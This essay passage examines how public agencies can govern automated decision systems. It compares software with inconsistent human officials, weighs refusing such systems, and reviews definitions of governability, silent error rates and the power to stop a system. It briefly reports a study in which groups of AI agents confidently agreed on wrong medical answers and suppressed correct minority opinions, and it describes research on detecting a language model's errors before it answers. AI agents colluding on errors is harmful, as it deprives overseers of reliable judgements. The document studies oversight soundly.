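Holding a company liable for wrong decisions is difficult because somebody has to notice the loss and prove its cause. Suppose a wrong decision does $5,000 of harm, and one victim in 50 proves the mistake. If the company pays each successful claimant $5,000, its mistakes cost it an average of $100 each. It would have to pay $250,000 per proven case to bear the full cost, and few courts would award that.

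Even obvious losses can take years to establish. Disabled people in Idaho could see that the state's Medicaid programme had cut their support by 20% to 30%, but nobody explained why. According to Liu and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and hired experts to reverse-engineer the software behind the cuts. The experts found that many of its determinations were essentially arbitrary. A judge ordered the state to disclose and test the assessment, and litigation to enforce that order was still under way in 2025.

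Insurers have the same problem, because they set prices from records of past losses. An insurer without such records will probably refuse to sell the policy or require an audit first. If it requires an audit, insurance helps by prompting the missing measurement, which supports the argument's second premise. Liability also can't give the owner a means of correction, so an owner who can't change or stop the software can only keep paying.

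### How consistent are human officials?

Governments have relied for centuries on officials whose error rates nobody measured, and few people would call all of that work ungoverned. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that public bodies should compare an automated tool with the people who now do the job, whose judgement suffers from fatigue, confirmation bias and racial bias.

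American immigration judges show how inconsistent people can be. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonprofit that collects court data, compared judges' asylum decisions over six years. Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in the San Francisco court and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. TRAC found that New York judges' denial rates already ranged from 9.5% to 91.6% in 2007.

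These figures set a minimum on the error rate, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. Suppose two judges hear equally strong sets of cases, and the share that deserves asylum is *g*. A judge who grants a share *a* must be wrong in at least |*a* − *g*| of cases, and one who grants a share *b* in at least |*b* − *g*|. Whatever *g* is, these two add up to at least |*a* − *b*|, so

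average error rate of the two judges ≥ |*a* − *b*| / 2.

For the San Francisco pair, that minimum is 46%. The real minimum may be lower, because judges in the same court can hear different kinds of cases, and these two are the most extreme there. But their caseloads would have to differ enormously to explain the whole gap.

In Britain, Home Office officials make the initial decisions on asylum claims, and the department scores a sample of their work. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), as quoted by the immigration-law service EIN, reported that 42% of the decisions sampled in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". An official can handle a claim badly and still reach the right result, so this figure is not the share of decisions that were wrong. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework*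 (2026) found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. The inspectors blamed, among other things, a focus on productivity, rushed recruitment and weak feedback.

### When a simple formula beats an expert

Statistical rules often predict better than people. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the results. Of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors, one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the research from Burgess's study to a 2000 review of 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were clearly better than experts in 46% of them, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%.

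Recht explains why this happens almost by definition when both sides have the same information and are judged on average performance. Suppose 70% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend. A rule that predicts reoffending for all of them is right 70% of the time. An expert who predicts it for 70% of them, but can't tell which 70%, is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The expert can win by noticing information the rule doesn't use. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a rule would predict that a man who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday will go this Friday, but an expert who knows he has just broken his leg can predict that he won't.

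This research gives agencies a strong reason to try software, but it is a poor defence of software that nobody measures. Researchers knew the rules had done better because they compared the rules' predictions with what happened. An agency can't assume that its own system would do as well. The Epic sepsis tool, for example, did much worse in outside tests than its maker had claimed. Coglianese and Lai, who favour automation, say agencies should avoid machine learning if they lack suitable data, a precise goal or the resources to test and oversee it. They also call validation vital to justifying its use.

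### Scale, shared errors and reasons

A program can be more likely than a group of officials to make a very large number of mistakes, even if both make the same number on average. In a hypothetical agency, 100 officials each decide 1,000 cases a year, and each independently has a 5% chance of misreading a rule in a way that makes 40% of their decisions wrong. On average, five officials will misread it and make 2,000 wrong decisions in total, with only about a 1% chance of more than 4,000. If one program with the same 5% chance of the same fault decided all 100,000 cases, the average would still be 2,000, but there would be a 95% chance of no wrong decisions and a 5% chance of 40,000.

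Officials don't always err independently, because a government that chooses its officials can shift their decisions together, much as a programmer can shift a program's. In June 2026, American immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases, according to TRAC (2026), compared with about 81% in August 2025. One factor was that 279 judges had been fired or had resigned over two fiscal years, about 38% of the number employed at the start.

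Replacing one program with several AI reviewers may not restore the independence either. Seck cites a study in which groups of AI agents discussed 3,600 medical cases. Agents with the same weaknesses sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer, and in 24% to 38% of cases the group suppressed a correct minority opinion.

Uniform decisions also hide errors. TRAC exposed disagreement in the immigration courts by comparing judges. If a single program had decided every case, TRAC would have found no disagreement, and the formula above would have given a minimum error rate of zero.

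A shared program makes the same mistake everywhere, but it should be easier to repair. Coglianese and Lai point out that changing one algorithm may take less effort than retraining many people, and the Home Office's experience supports them. Inspectors urged it in 2021 to publish a service standard for asylum decisions, and nearly five years later it still had none. A system that nobody can correct loses the advantage of easier repair but still repeats its mistakes.

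People also expect officials to give reasons. Coglianese and Lai reply that human judgement is a black box too, and that American courts would probably accept a general account of how an algorithm works and what data it uses. They may be right about the law, but a general account is much less useful to the person affected than a specific reason. A claimant who reads "you earned $500 in the week of 3 March" can use a payslip to dispute it. The stated reason may not be why the official made the decision, but it gives an appeal body something to check.

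Comparing software with officials therefore shows that perfection is the wrong standard, but not that a system with uncounted errors is governed. If officials' errors are also unknown and nobody can correct them, the original argument applies to officials too. In practice, supervisors can usually retrain or move an official, or take cases away from them, whereas nobody can correct the system in the third premise.

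### Refusing to use the system

If a system can't be governed, an agency can decline to use it. Wang and colleagues make the best-known case for refusal, against what they call predictive optimisation. The term covers software that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future, which someone then uses to make a decision about that person. COMPAS is an example, but Indiana's welfare software was not, because people had written its rules.

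They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, from which they compiled 47 apparent examples, and studied eight of them closely. They looked for seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for what matters.
- The training data may differ from the cases the system meets.
- People's futures may be too hard to predict.
- The system may work worse for some groups, which software changes alone can't put right.
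- A proper appeals process may use up the savings.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the system.

Wang and colleagues found full or partial evidence of every flaw in each of the eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, so developers should have to justify them before use, as Green would require agencies to do. Their thesis, as stated in the final version published in 2024, is that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms".

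A proposal to ration joint replacements illustrates the limits of prediction. Its developers estimated that withholding surgery from the riskiest 10% of American Medicare patients would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die within a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would survive the year, so about 79% of the postponements would be based on a wrong prediction. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of waiting compares with the harm of a futile operation, as in the break-even rule described earlier.

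The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is persuasive, because they have the data and the people affected don't. The argument for a general presumption against these systems is weaker. Wang and colleagues mostly measure the systems against their developers' promises, but a system can fall short of those promises and still do better than what it replaced. Liu and colleagues call for comparing systems with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", the way an organisation would decide without the software. They describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, a gain the university would have missed if it had refused on principle to use such a system.

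Refusing to use an automated system can cause unseen harm. If officials get 20% of 1,000 weekly decisions wrong and the software would get 10% wrong, every week of refusal causes 100 extra mistakes. Wang and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

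They also suggest alternatives that need no prediction. An agency could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though this suits research grants better than bail, where people in the same position have a strong claim to the same treatment. An agency could also serve people by category, as American states did when they offered early COVID-19 vaccines to health workers and older people first. People could understand those categories and argue about them in public.

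Refusal is the most convincing of the five replies for the system in the original argument, but it means accepting the argument's conclusion and is possible only before launch. After launch, refusing to use the system means shutting it down, which nobody has the power to do.

### Recent definitions of governability

Several organisations and researchers have defined what makes a system governable, and their definitions mostly combine the same two abilities as the second premise. In 2020 the US Department of Defense made "governable" one of its principles for AI. It promised to build systems that could detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people could disengage or deactivate if they behaved in unintended ways. The principle may carry less weight now. Defense One (2026) reports that the department's new strategy discusses responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism,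 In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Simons and Broniatowski define governability as the degree to which people can know, interpret, act on and correct a system as an organisation uses it in practice. Including interpretation is useful because an executive who receives an error rate without knowing what it means for borrowers may do nothing with it. Simons and Broniatowski had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender, from system owner to executive, and apply a well-known American risk framework to difficult cases. Another AI step scored the 120 answers. The simulated staff could usually turn the framework into tasks for their own role, but often failed to connect those tasks to anyone with authority to act. This is a plausible account of what goes wrong in companies, although no real employee took part.

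Other definitions of governability require more than error detection and a stop button. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed set of tests for robots, treats governability as broader than safety. A robot that refuses most tasks may be safe but leave no record that a reviewer can use. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls for people to be able to intervene without watching the system constantly, which matters for any system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

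*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) sorts AI models by whether their errors can be detected before they finish an answer, and whether anyone can then correct them. The four categories are governable, "monitor only", "steer blind" (correctable, but without warning of errors) and ungovernable. Ruddell looked for warning signs inside three small instruction-following language models. Two gave none before a wrong answer. The third gave a signal 57 tokens, or short pieces of text, ahead. When he added some randomness to that model's word choice, as most products do, he detected the signal only 34% of the time. Ruddell works for a start-up in this field, and the models are tiny by late-2026 standards, so the categories are more useful than the results.

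Seck's proposal to count silent errors, meaning wrong decisions that the system doesn't refer to a person, is the easiest of these to turn into a number:

silent error rate = error rate × share of errors not referred.

A system that is wrong 10% of the time but refers nine in ten of its errors to a reviewer has a silent error rate of 1%. For an agency with few reviewers, that rate may matter more than accuracy.

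Seck's own evidence for the measure is very limited. His design made no silent errors in 11 cases, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a silent error rate as high as 24%. The paper says the design got ten of the 11 cases right, but its case-by-case results show two wrong answers. The design caught both, which at the same confidence level is compatible with a long-run catch rate as low as 22%. It also held back seven of the 11 cases for a person to review, and picking seven at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time.

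A system can reach a silent error rate of zero by referring every case, so anyone who reports the rate should also report the share of cases referred.

### Measurement or the power to stop first?

An agency that has neither measured a system's errors nor secured the power to stop it may have to choose which to do first. One argument for measuring first is that the power to stop a system is hard to use well without knowing its error rate. Dutch public bodies, for example, ended many AI systems that were working as expected. Counting errors may also show that the system is acceptable, so the agency need not renegotiate its contract. If the errors are unacceptable, the count can help the agency win the power to stop the system, much as Michigan's first batch of reversals prompted a demand for a full review.

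Measurement doesn't reliably lead to correction. The Home Office scored its asylum decisions and went on missing its targets for more than two years. By contrast, Michigan and HMRC rightly halted their systems before they had a full count of the errors. Officials can often act on triggers that don't depend on knowing the error rate, and an agency that has the power to stop a system can also limit its use while counting the errors.

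The exposure formula helps to compare the two orders. Suppose that, for the system that makes 100 wrong decisions a week, an audit takes eight weeks and negotiating the right to stop the system takes 40. An agency that audits first and then negotiates allows 4,800 wrong decisions before it can stop the system. One that negotiates first, then caps the system at 50 cases a week during the audit, allows 4,040 by the end of the audit. One that starts both at once allows 4,000 by the time both are finished.

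Before launch, an agency should secure the power to stop the system before it works on measuring errors. That power is easy to add to a contract before it is signed, and an agency that keeps its files can count errors later. If the system is already running without that power, the agency should start counting errors immediately, because it can open its own files without anyone else's agreement, and should negotiate for the power to stop the system while it counts. If there is already good reason to suspend the system, trying to stop it is more urgent than measuring its errors.

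If a system's error rate can't be measured, as may be the case for decisions to remove children from their families, an agency can't justify using the system by promising to measure the rate later. From the first day, the agency needs the power to stop using the system and an agreed list of signs, other than an error rate, that would lead it to stop.
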